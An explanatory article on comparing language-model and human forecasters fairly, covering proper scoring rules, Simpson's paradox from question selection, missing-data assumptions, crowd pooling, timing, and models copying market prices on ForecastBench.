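# Comparing language model and human forecasters fairly when people choose which questions to answer

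## What is being compared, and how the choice of questions can reverse a ranking

In forecasting tournaments and on online forecasting platforms, people assign probabilities to events before anyone knows whether they will happen. The US intelligence community sponsored large tournaments in the early 2010s, and public platforms now score the forecasts of thousands of people. More recently, researchers have asked similar questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether the models forecast as well as people do.

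Human and language model forecasters are rarely scored on the same questions. People on a public platform answer only the questions that interest them, while a model in a benchmark (a standard test) usually answers every question. As a result, the worse forecaster can have the better average score.

### Questions and how they resolve

A forecasting question describes an event precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. For example, in early 2026 the online forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15 of that year. The question's resolution criteria specify what counts as a filing and which source will be used to settle the question. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers interpret the question differently, one of them will get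 a bad score through no fault of their own.

Once the outcome is known, the platform's administrators resolve the question. A yes/no question normally resolves Yes or No. It can also resolve Ambiguous, when nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled, when the facts are clear but an assumption built into the question has failed. Metaculus scores neither, so a tournament always has somewhat fewer scored questions than published ones. For numerical questions, such as "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in Q1 2026?", forecasters assign probabilities across the possible numbers.

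### The contestants

A "human" forecaster can mean several quite different things. The easiest to beat is usually a single user of a forecasting site. A crowd forecast combines many such users' forecasts into one probability. On Metaculus, this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, it is the price at which people trade a bet on the event. Crowd forecasts are hard to beat, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* attributes to their being less noisy and less biased than most of the individual forecasts in them, and to their updating more often. A model can therefore beat the typical user and still lose to the median of those same users, so a claim that a model "beats humans" means little unless we know which humans and whether their forecasts were pooled.

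Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in the intelligence community's tournaments, first identified them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project grouped the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams. Some people would reach the top 2% by luck alone, and their accuracy should drop the next year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the superforecasters' accuracy did not drop, two years in a row and across hundreds of questions.

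Metaculus hires its own elite forecasters, called Pros, as a human benchmark. In July 2026 it stated that every Pro had forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro had forecast on more than 900, and that it estimated all of them had ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform's forecasters. The main comparisons with models usually use the median forecast of a group of superforecasters or Pros, so the models are compared with a small crowd of very good forecasters.

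A machine forecaster may be a bare model or a bot. A bare model receives the text of a question and some instructions and returns a probability. It cannot look anything up, so it may forecast poorly just because its training data are out of date. A bot is a program that submits forecasts made by one or more models, usually after a news search. The simplest bots that Metaculus runs itself combine one model, one fixed prompt and one search service. Outside developers build more elaborate ones. For example, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several research processes in parallel and combines the results of multiple forecasting runs.

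### Two programmes that run such comparisons

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design of the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of the same name. Every two weeks, the benchmark releases 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms ("Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"). The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series using templates, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots over a coming period than its recent average. Early descriptions give 1,000 questions a round because the first rounds also included 500 "combination" questions, each pairing two ordinary ones. Models have to answer the full set, while the two human groups, members of the public and superforecasters, answered a sample of 200 with no combination questions. As of July 2026, the Forecasting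 Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave 2024 as the last time superforecasters had taken part. Since market questions can stay open for years, the original design provisionally scores forecasts on unresolved ones by their distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the benchmark's two leaderboards, a Tournament board that allows search, extra training and any other aid, and a Baseline board for models without such aids.

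Metaculus runs a series of bot tournaments, now called FutureEval. The main one restarts every four months, has $50,000 in prizes, and includes yes/no, numeric and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions and a team of ten Pros answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. By the summer season the number of bots had grown to 274, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the Pros' lead was not statistically significant. Bots can miss questions too. The spring winner answered 288 of the 297, while one rival with a very high average answered only 51.

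### Two scores, and what makes them proper

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster's final score is the average over all the questions they answered. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

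The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is zero.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 99% chance, another gives it 99.9%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A wrong forecast of 100% would score minus infinity, and Metaculus, whose scores all build on the log score, accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions.

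Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the actual outcome, applied to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80 and zero scores higher still, so forecasters can score better by exaggerating.

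The Brier score removes that temptation, and a little algebra shows how. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. It is zero when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. With *p* at 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and forecasts of 70% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.17.

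The second term makes average scores misleading. It doesn't contain *f*, so skill can't change it. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance. If two forecasters both know the exact probabilities, but one answers only questions like the coin flip and the other only questions like the near-certainty, they will get those two scores, and a reader who sees only the averages will conclude that the second is five times as accurate. The log score has the same problem, with expected scores of −0.69 and −0.20 for the same pair.

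A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score gives forecasters their best expected score on a question when they report what they believe, but it doesn't govern which questions they answer. A forecaster can report every belief honestly and still lower their average Brier score by skipping questions they consider close to 50-50.

Published ForecastBench results may show a third number, the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as one minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. Always answering 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. They first described the index as strictly proper but withdrew the claim in March 2026, because on a single question the index rewards answers of 0% or 100%. This distortion nearly disappears by ten independent questions. The index ranks forecasters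 in the same order as the Brier score, so it keeps any unfairness caused by forecasters answering different questions.

### Twenty questions

In a hypothetical pool of 20 yes/no questions, ten are easy and ten are harder for everyone. A model answers all 20, and its average Brier score is 0.04 on the easy questions and 0.22 on the hard ones. A forecaster would get the same scores by always giving the correct outcome a probability of 80% on the easy questions and about 53% on the hard ones.

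A person forecasts on the same pool and is slightly worse at both kinds, with 0.06 on easy questions and 0.24 on hard ones. But the person answers only ten questions, eight easy and two hard. The person's coverage, the share of the available questions that a forecaster answered, is 50%, against the model's 100%. (Metaculus also uses "coverage" for the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecast was standing, which is a different quantity.)

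| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all 20 questions | 10 × 0.04 = 0.40 | 10 × 0.22 = 2.20 | 2.60 | 2.60 / 20 = **0.130** |
| Person, 10 chosen questions | 8 × 0.06 = 0.48 | 2 × 0.24 = 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 / 10 = **0.096** |
| Model, the same 10 questions | 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 | 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.76 / 10 = **0.076** |

A leaderboard of plain averages would put the person first, with 0.096 against the model's 0.130, although the model is better on both easy and hard questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. On the ten questions that both answered, the model comes first, with 0.076 against the person's 0.096. The gap is also 0.020 within each kind of question.

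The person's apparent lead of 0.034 combines two effects. Worse forecasting raises the person's average score by 0.020 relative to the model's, while an easier mix of questions lowers it by 0.054. Easy questions make up 80% of the person's answers but only 50% of the pool, and the person's average is 0.18 lower on easy questions than on hard ones, so the mix lowers the overall average by 0.30 × 0.18. A less lopsided mix can also reverse the ranking. With seven easy questions and three hard ones, the person would average 0.114 and still look better than the model. With six easy and four hard, the person would average 0.132, slightly worse than the model.

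A bigger sample would not correct the ranking. If the pool held 2,000 questions and the person answered 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones, the averages would be the same, but their margins of error would be smaller, so the wrong ranking would look more certain.

The distortion can also make a person look worse. Suppose someone is better than the model on both kinds of question, scoring 0.02 on easy ones and 0.20 on hard ones, but finds easy questions dull and answers only two of them, along with eight hard ones. That person averages 0.164 and looks worse than the model, which averages 0.130, though the model would have scored 0.184 on those ten questions. A reader who doesn't know which questions people picked can't tell whether a published average makes them look better or worse than they are.

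Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench first ranked forecasters by plain Brier scores, which worked while people and models were all answering the same questions. This stopped working once the question sets diverged, so they switched to a score that adjusts for each question's difficulty.

Comparing forecasters only on the questions they both answered fixes the 20-question example because the person there used only selection by difficulty, favouring questions that are easier for everyone. People may also use selection by advantage, choosing questions on which they expect to do better against others than they usually do. A nurse might answer the questions about hospital admissions and skip the ones about interest rates. The shared questions would then cover the nurse's best subject, so a comparison on them would be accurate for hospital admissions but would overstate the nurse's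 relative skill on everything else.

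## How people choose questions, and what that does to their scores

The Good Judgment Project let its participants choose their questions, and on average they skipped almost 66% of them, according to *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017). Between September 2011 and July 2014, more than 4,300 people made about 458,000 forecasts on over 300 events. The average participant answered 55 questions a year.

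The project told participants to aim for the lowest average Brier score on the questions they chose. Its leaderboard gave them their peers' median score on any question they skipped (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Under that rule, people gain by skipping questions on which they expect to do worse than their peers, but not by skipping questions that are hard for everyone.

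Bo and colleagues consider it safe to assume that people pick topics they know well, or events that look easy to predict, and that this usually makes them look more skilled than they are. Picking easy events is selection by difficulty, and picking familiar topics can be selection by advantage. A comparison has to handle these two kinds of selection differently, so it matters how common each is.

### Easy questions and familiar ones

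The clearest measurements come from trivia. *Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) describes an experiment that Bennett and three colleagues first published as *Making a Wiser Crowd*. Eighty-three people saw 100 fairly easy questions in blocks of 20, rated the difficulty of each, and answered five per block. People in one group chose their five, while those in the other group were given five at random. The choosers answered 86% correctly and the others 67%.

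The more difficult people rated a question on average, the fewer chose it (a correlation of −0.90), and seven questions were not chosen by anyone. People also favoured questions that they rated as easier than their peers did, answering 38% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

Bennett's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of choice contributed. If we average the success rates question by question, so that every question counts equally, the choosers' figure falls from 86% to 79%, while the other group's stays at 67%. About 7 points of the 19-point gain therefore came from easy questions attracting more answers. The remaining 12 or so came from choosers doing better than the other group on the same questions, which is what selection by advantage would produce. On a harder set of 100 questions, choosing raised average accuracy only from 49% to 54%, and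 it is unclear from the data whether that gain was real.

Forecasting may be different because people choosing a trivia question can check whether they know the answer, while forecasters have to guess how well they will predict something that hasn't happened yet, often before doing any research. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) tested how choice affects accuracy among novices recruited online, using 25 geopolitical questions. In one experiment, 270 people each forecast three questions from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25, so those with the smallest menu had no choice. People with larger menus tended to report knowing more about their topics, but their Brier scores were not detectably better. The scores weren't adjusted for difficulty, so they should have improved with larger menus if the novices had been good at spotting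 either easy questions or their own strengths. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed a small one.

In a second experiment, all 307 participants forecast the three questions they had ranked highest, but half of them believed the questions were assigned at random. This belief didn't detectably affect their accuracy. Having a choice doesn't seem to make forecasters try much harder, at least in a single session.

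Atanasov and Himmelstein also found no correlation between accuracy and self-rated expertise among 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. However, they compared people with one another, which doesn't test whether a given person forecasts better on the topics where they feel most expert, as selection by advantage requires. So there is good evidence for selection by advantage in trivia, but little in forecasting. It is also hard to generalize from the novices' results to experienced forecasters with real specialties, who are the most likely to serve as a benchmark for models.

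### When people answer, and who keeps answering

Forecasters on a public platform also choose when to answer. Bo and colleagues note that Brier scores improve on most questions as the resolution date approaches, because more information becomes available. Suppose the true probability of an event is 70% when the question opens and 95% in its last week. A forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on the first day and 0.0475 in the last week. If a model has to answer on the first day and people can wait, the people will look better than they are, even when both answer the same questions.

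Skill can matter more than timing, though. The blog post *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Waiting can also lead to worse scores, because when an event suddenly happens just before its deadline, the people who had become confident that it wouldn't happen score worst.

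Finally, people choose whether to stay active, and the evidence on who does so is mixed. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, added question choice to a statistical model of forecasting ability. They found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that data on question choice helped the model estimate ability better than forecasts alone did. Atanasov and Himmelstein found instead that, among their 515 forecasters, people who answered more questions were somewhat less accurate. The correlation between the number of questions and the size of the errors was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Mellers and colleagues had earlier reported a correlation of only 0.07 in data from the same project.

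Both results could be right. The 515 people in the sample had all forecast at least twice on ten or more questions, so the sample left out people who barely took part, who may also be inaccurate. Among committed forecasters, those who take on more questions may have less time for each. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that people in the sample who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate.

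Keeping only people who answered most of the questions can greatly change which humans a language model is compared with. Bo and colleagues first fitted their statistical model to 241 participants who had each answered at least 127 of 157 questions. This cut the share of missing forecasts to 8%, but 38% of the group were superforecasters, a title the project gave to only the top 2% each year. A language model that lost to the average member of this group might still beat the average participant.

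Inactivity also affects scores on questions that people have answered. The Good Judgment Project scored a person's latest forecast every day until they changed it, so people who lost interest in a question kept being scored on an outdated forecast. Compared with a model that gives a fresh answer every week, they would look worse than if someone had asked them again.

### Which questions platforms write, and which ones researchers score

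Platforms write questions about what interests their users, which shapes the pool before forecasters choose from it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions by source and topic. About half of the questions from Polymarket concerned sport, compared with under 3% of those from Metaculus, where science and technology was the largest category. Half of the entire set came from a single database of armed conflicts. If models are relatively good at sport and people at science, a benchmark that takes more questions from Polymarket will favour the models, even if everyone answers every question.

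Writing questions after the fact from old news articles introduces another skew, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from a dataset built by Dai and colleagues, about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this in advance. They found that even weak classifiers could exploit such shortcuts to answer over 80% of the dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

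Even a selection that looks balanced can penalise good forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on questions about simulated worlds, describes choosing questions so that their true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Suppose events of some type happen 10% of the time, and a forecaster who knows only this always says 10%. About half of the events in the chosen set will happen, so the forecaster will average 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. On one set of questions about the strategy game FreeCiv, a constant 50% forecast beat all 24 models. Its score got worse when the researchers reweighted the questions to undo part of the selection, but it still beat every model, so the even spread explains only some of the result.

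Researchers also select questions when they drop those that have not resolved. Imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a different event will happen before 2036, and each event has a true probability of 30%. After one year, five of the events have happened. The other 95 questions can't resolve No until 2036, so a study that scores only resolved questions will include just the five that resolved Yes. A forecaster who correctly said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 on each, while one who wrongly said 90% gets 0.01. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) documents this bias in Metaculus data, and *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) excludes 35 Metaculus events to avoid it. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

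### What the missing answers depend on

Whether we can correct for missing answers depends on why they are missing. Suppose every forecaster has a score on every question, but we can't see the scores on the questions they skipped. Statisticians call answers missing at random if, once we account for what we can observe, such as the question's difficulty and topic, the chance that a forecaster skipped it doesn't depend on the score they would have got. If it still depends on that score, the answers are missing not at random.

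The name "missing at random" is slightly misleading, since people may skip questions deliberately. In the 20-question example, the person preferred easy questions but chose among the hard ones without regard to how well they would do on each. We can therefore estimate their score on the whole pool, which is half easy and half hard, by giving equal weight to their averages of 0.06 on easy questions and 0.24 on hard ones. The result is 0.150, which correctly ranks the person behind the model, at 0.130.

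The nurse who prefers questions about hospital admissions is a harder case. If the nurse also answered a few randomly chosen questions about interest rates, we could weight the two topics in the same way. If the nurse answered none, we have no evidence of how well they forecast interest rates. And if the nurse skipped individual questions because they privately felt they knew too little, we couldn't correct for this using any recorded feature of the questions.

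We can't determine which of these situations we are in from the collected forecasts alone, because we would need the missing scores. One way to get evidence is to assign some questions at random, as Bennett and Widmer and colleagues did.

Bo and colleagues tested how well their item response model, which estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together, works when answers are missing. They simulated 300 forecasters with known skill and deleted between 20% and 80% of their answers. The correlation between true and estimated skill was 0.97 with complete data, 0.88 with 80% of answers missing at random, and 0.85 with 80% missing not at random.

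These results are encouraging for selection that depends on general skill, such as good forecasters answering more questions. But the second simulation did not test selection by advantage, where forecasters pick the questions that suit them, because the chance of skipping a question depended only on a forecaster's overall skill.

### Twenty questions, with a person who knows their strengths

A small change to the 20-question example shows how selection by advantage can affect scores. The model's scores stay the same, as do the averages the person would get on all the easy questions and on all the hard ones. The person still answers eight easy questions and two hard ones, but now picks the two hard questions that suit them best. They score 0.14 on those two and would have scored 0.265 on the other eight hard questions.

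| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 easy questions, answered | 8 × 0.06 = 0.48 | 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 |
| 2 hard questions, answered | 2 × 0.14 = 0.28 | 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 |
| **Mean on the 10 shared questions** | 0.76 / 10 = **0.076** | 0.76 / 10 = **0.076** |
| 2 easy questions, skipped by the person | 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |
| 8 hard questions, skipped by the person | 8 × 0.265 = 2.12 | 8 × 0.22 = 1.76 |
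| **Mean on all 20 questions** | 3.00 / 20 = **0.150** | 2.60 / 20 = **0.130** |

The model and the person tie exactly on the shared questions, although the model is better by 0.020 over the whole pool. The person is no more skilled than in the first version of the example, where comparing them on the shared questions correctly put the model ahead by 0.020.

Correcting for difficulty makes the error larger. Weighting the person's observed averages on easy and hard questions equally, as before, gives (0.06 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.100, which is much better than the model's 0.130. The correction assumes that the two hard questions the person answered are typical of all ten, but the person chose them because they were atypical.

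Comparing the two sides on shared questions therefore removes selection by difficulty but not selection by advantage. It fully removes selection by difficulty only if the gap between the two sides is about the same on easy and hard questions. If a person matches the model on easy questions and falls behind only on hard ones, a shared set made up mostly of easy questions will understate the model's lead. Weighting the questions by difficulty can fix this, provided that the person's answers at each level of difficulty are typical of how they forecast at that level.

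The size of the remaining error depends on coverage. Call the person's average score minus the model's the gap. Then

gap on shared questions − gap on all questions = (1 − coverage) × (gap on shared questions − gap on skipped questions)

In the example, coverage is 50%. The gap is zero on the shared questions and 0.040 on the skipped ones, so scoring only the shared questions understates the model's lead by 0.5 × 0.040 = 0.020. If the person had answered 90% of the questions, with the same two gaps, the error would be only 0.004. Nobody can observe the gap on skipped questions, but someone running a comparison can try plausible values and see whether the ranking changes. With high coverage, only an implausibly large gap would change it.

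### Crowd forecasts come from volunteers

People's choice of questions can still affect the comparison when the human side is a platform's crowd forecast, even though the crowd has a forecast on nearly every question. Each of these forecasts combines the views of the people who chose to answer that question. Nurses may supply much of the forecast on hospital admissions, and economists much of the one on interest rates. The crowd can therefore benefit from selection by advantage on every question, though few of its members could do as well across the whole set. The same is true of a market price, which comes from people who chose to bet.

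Bennett points out that participants selected themselves in the most famous example of crowd wisdom, Francis Galton's 1907 report on nearly 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair who guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was within 1% of the true weight, but they had all paid sixpence to enter the contest, so people with no idea what an ox weighs may have stayed out. In Bennett's experiment with easy trivia questions, the majority answer was right 82.5% of the time among people who chose their questions and 73% among those who didn't, although the statistical evidence for this particular difference was weak.

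It is unclear whether forecasting crowds benefit in the same way. A team that included Bennett in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later tournament sponsored by US intelligence, at first let its forecasters choose questions freely. After seven weeks, 54% of their forecasts were on a quarter of the 111 available questions. The team then started offering forecasters only the ten least popular questions whenever they wanted a new one. Its combined forecasts went from about 11% worse than a control group's to about 8% better, but a statistical test was inconclusive about whether the restriction caused the improvement.

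When people choose which questions to answer, some questions also attract very few forecasters. Before the restriction, many of the team's questions had as few as five forecasters after a full week. The most popular questions had more forecasts than necessary. In a simulation on 18 resolved questions, keeping at most 75 forecasts per question made the crowd's Brier score less than 1% worse. A published crowd forecast may therefore combine forecasts from hundreds of people on one question and only five on another, but a model's average score against "the crowd" doesn't account for this difference.

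## Deciding what to hold equal: information, timing and numbers of forecasters

Whether it is fair to compare a model with a crowd of volunteers depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The evaluator has to decide that first, and then choose how many forecasters to put on each side, when they forecast, and what information they can see.

### Choosing the target

An aid agency might want forecasts every month on the same questions about each country it works in. It needs to know how accurate a model is across that whole fixed list. The right test is to draw a random sample from the list and have both the model and the human forecasters answer every question in it.

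Suppose a hospital relies on the forecasts of one nurse, who forecasts only some things, and wants to know whether a model would do better on those. The nurse should choose questions freely, and the model should then answer the same ones. Selection by advantage would bias an estimate for the aid agency's list, but it is part of what the hospital's test should measure.

Someone who already has a crowd forecast, such as a market price, needs to know whether a model would add anything to it. The test is to blend the two forecasts and see whether the blend beats the crowd alone. A model can pass even if it is less accurate than the crowd. For example, two events both happen. The crowd had given them 60% and 90%, for an average Brier score of 0.085, and the model had given them 90% and 50%, for a worse score of 0.130. Averaging the forecasts gives 75% and 70%, which scores 0.076 and beats both.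 If *w* is the weight on the model,

blend's Brier score = *w* × model's score + (1 − *w*) × crowd's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × average squared gap between their forecasts

The last term shows why including a less accurate forecaster can help. The further apart the two sides' forecasts are, the more the blend improves on the weighted average of their scores.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran this test on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They asked it about 322 prediction markets, each at five dates, and compared every forecast with the market price. The system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111, but a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106. By the formula above, the system and the market must typically have differed by around 20 percentage points. The five questions from each market share one outcome, so the 1,610 questions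 provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system beat the price, scoring 0.075 against 0.097, and blending in the price made the system's score slightly worse.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a model's forecasts with the market price improved predictions, though only in markets where people bet on which keywords would come up in companies' earnings calls.

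Trading profit is a poor substitute for any of these tests. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes bets against extreme prices that were mostly wrong but made money overall because a few large wins outweighed the losses.

### One forecaster or many

Crowd forecasts beat most of their members partly for a mathematical reason. On any question, the members' average Brier score equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If five people give 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to an event that happens, their scores average 0.11, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Two of the five scored better than the average forecast, but different people tend to come closest on different questions, so few beat it over many questions.

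The median of those five forecasts is also 70%. Alur and colleagues found that on ForecastBench the median scored slightly better than the average for superforecasters (0.111 against 0.112) and clearly better for the public (0.145 against 0.159). The superforecaster median combines about eight people per question, and the public median about 49.

Individual superforecasters are a weaker benchmark than the superforecaster median. The preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) lists scores for 23 superforecasters who each answered at least 20 of 56 market questions. The only one who answered all 56 scored 0.099, worse than the median's 0.087 on the same questions.

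When the Forecasting Research Institute announced that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, trailed the superforecasters by 0.02, a reader objected that the comparison was between one model and the median of a crowd. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. The objection is sound if we want to know whether a model forecasts as well as an expert. But someone who can already consult a group of experts would still want to know whether the model beats their median.

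Deciding what counts as one model is also difficult, because a developer can run a model many times and pool the answers. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.118 on ForecastBench with one forecast per question and 0.114 when they averaged ten. The Cassi AI system central to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 parity claim combines forecasts from several models, so comparing it with a median of human forecasts is more like comparing two groups of forecasters.

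Comparing teams rather than individuals can change the result even when everyone answers the same questions. Metaculus compares teams by a head-to-head score, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots did worse. In spring 2026, the median forecasts of ten bots scored −1.25 against those of ten Pros, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot.

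The bots therefore looked nearly level with the Pros as a team but clearly behind them as individuals, possibly because the bots disagreed with one another more and so gained more from pooling. Pooling does not always help. Wilson reports that in the summer season the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pro team, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A fair comparison between crowds therefore has to match how selectively their members were chosen as well as how many there are.

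Individual bots do better against ordinary competitors. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament in August 2026, while it was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots. People in an open tournament choose which questions to answer and when, so the standings reflect participation as well as accuracy.

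### One moment or a question's whole life

Metaculus mainly uses spot scores to compare bots with Pros. These count only the forecast in place at one set time. Other scores average a forecaster's accuracy over the whole time a question was open, which rewards people who keep updating.

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and on the first day a model and a person both forecast 60%. Halfway through, news makes the event much more likely. The person moves to 90%, but nobody runs the model again. The event happens. A spot score taken on the first day gives both 0.16. Averaged over the 100 days, the model's score is still 0.16, while the person's is 0.085. Noticing the news and judging its importance takes skill, but the averaged scores don't test whether the model has that skill, because it was run only once.

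The right choice depends on how people will use the forecasts. A spot score suits someone who has to make a decision on a known date, because it measures how accurate the forecasts are on that date. Someone following a risk as it develops needs the average score over time, and should rerun the model at least as often as people can update their forecasts.

Timing matters just as much when models are compared with a market. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models that knew only their training data with prices on the prediction market Manifold. The final price before each market closed had a Brier score of 0.098, far better than the models, but it reflected everything traders had learned since the models' training ended. The researchers therefore also compared the models with the price on each model's training cutoff date. The market was still more accurate, which the researchers attribute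 to traders pooling their knowledge and learning from one another's estimates.

A ten-day difference in information can affect scores. ForecastBench records a market's price when it builds a question set and again ten days later, when forecasts are due. *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis by the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026), compares the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The earlier price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the later one 0.077, so a forecaster who only copied the later price would beat one who copied the earlier price.

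### How models can copy human forecasts

Models on ForecastBench's Tournament board, which allows search and other aids, receive the earlier market price in their instructions. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Its median distance from the price was half a percentage point, and it matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, since two good forecasters who work separately will also tend to agree. Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.5 and several other models simply copied the price.

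A model with a search tool can look up the market price and copy it, even if the price is left out of the instructions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on US interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, but according to its own explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but an AI that follows market trackers would be expected to match the market.

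Training data can contain human forecasts too. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model trained later could have learned their views.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the earlier price, which shows how much the price helps. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index. When they are converted back to Brier scores, the typical run improved from about 0.235, barely better than always forecasting 50%, to about 0.102 with the price. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored better still, at about 0.085.

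Alur and colleagues separated the effect of seeing the market price from the effect of searching for news by blocking their system's access to the largest prediction markets while it answered ForecastBench market questions.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model, with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

The model given the price but no search scored 0.103, while the price alone scored 0.096, so a reader who saw only the model's score might overestimate its skill. Alur and colleagues warn that this matters most when someone wants to use a model in a field with no market prices. The scores in the left column are a better guide for that use.

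The superforecasters in the 2024 round saw prices too, on all 90 market questions in the human set. Dominus quotes a superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Hiding the price from models alone would make that comparison less fair. A new comparison could show the price to both sides or hide it from both, depending on whether it will be available when people use the forecasts. If both sides can search the web, hiding the price also means blocking the sites that publish it.

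### The market price as the zero line

In August 2026, Dominus tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench does better than copying the market price. For each question, Dominus subtracted the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative average means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus included the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each entry's questions.

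Of the entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because, with hundreds of entries, some will beat the market by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of these had a real advantage, about two would still appear significantly better in an uncorrected test. Two did: Cassi AI's system, ahead by 0.022, and the superforecaster median, ahead by 0.017.

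Dominus argues that the results for the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be read without correction because other people had singled both out before the analysis. This is more convincing for the superforecasters, who became ForecastBench's human benchmark before any scores were known. Cassi's system attracted attention because it had already reached the top of the same leaderboard, so luck on those questions may partly explain why it was singled out.

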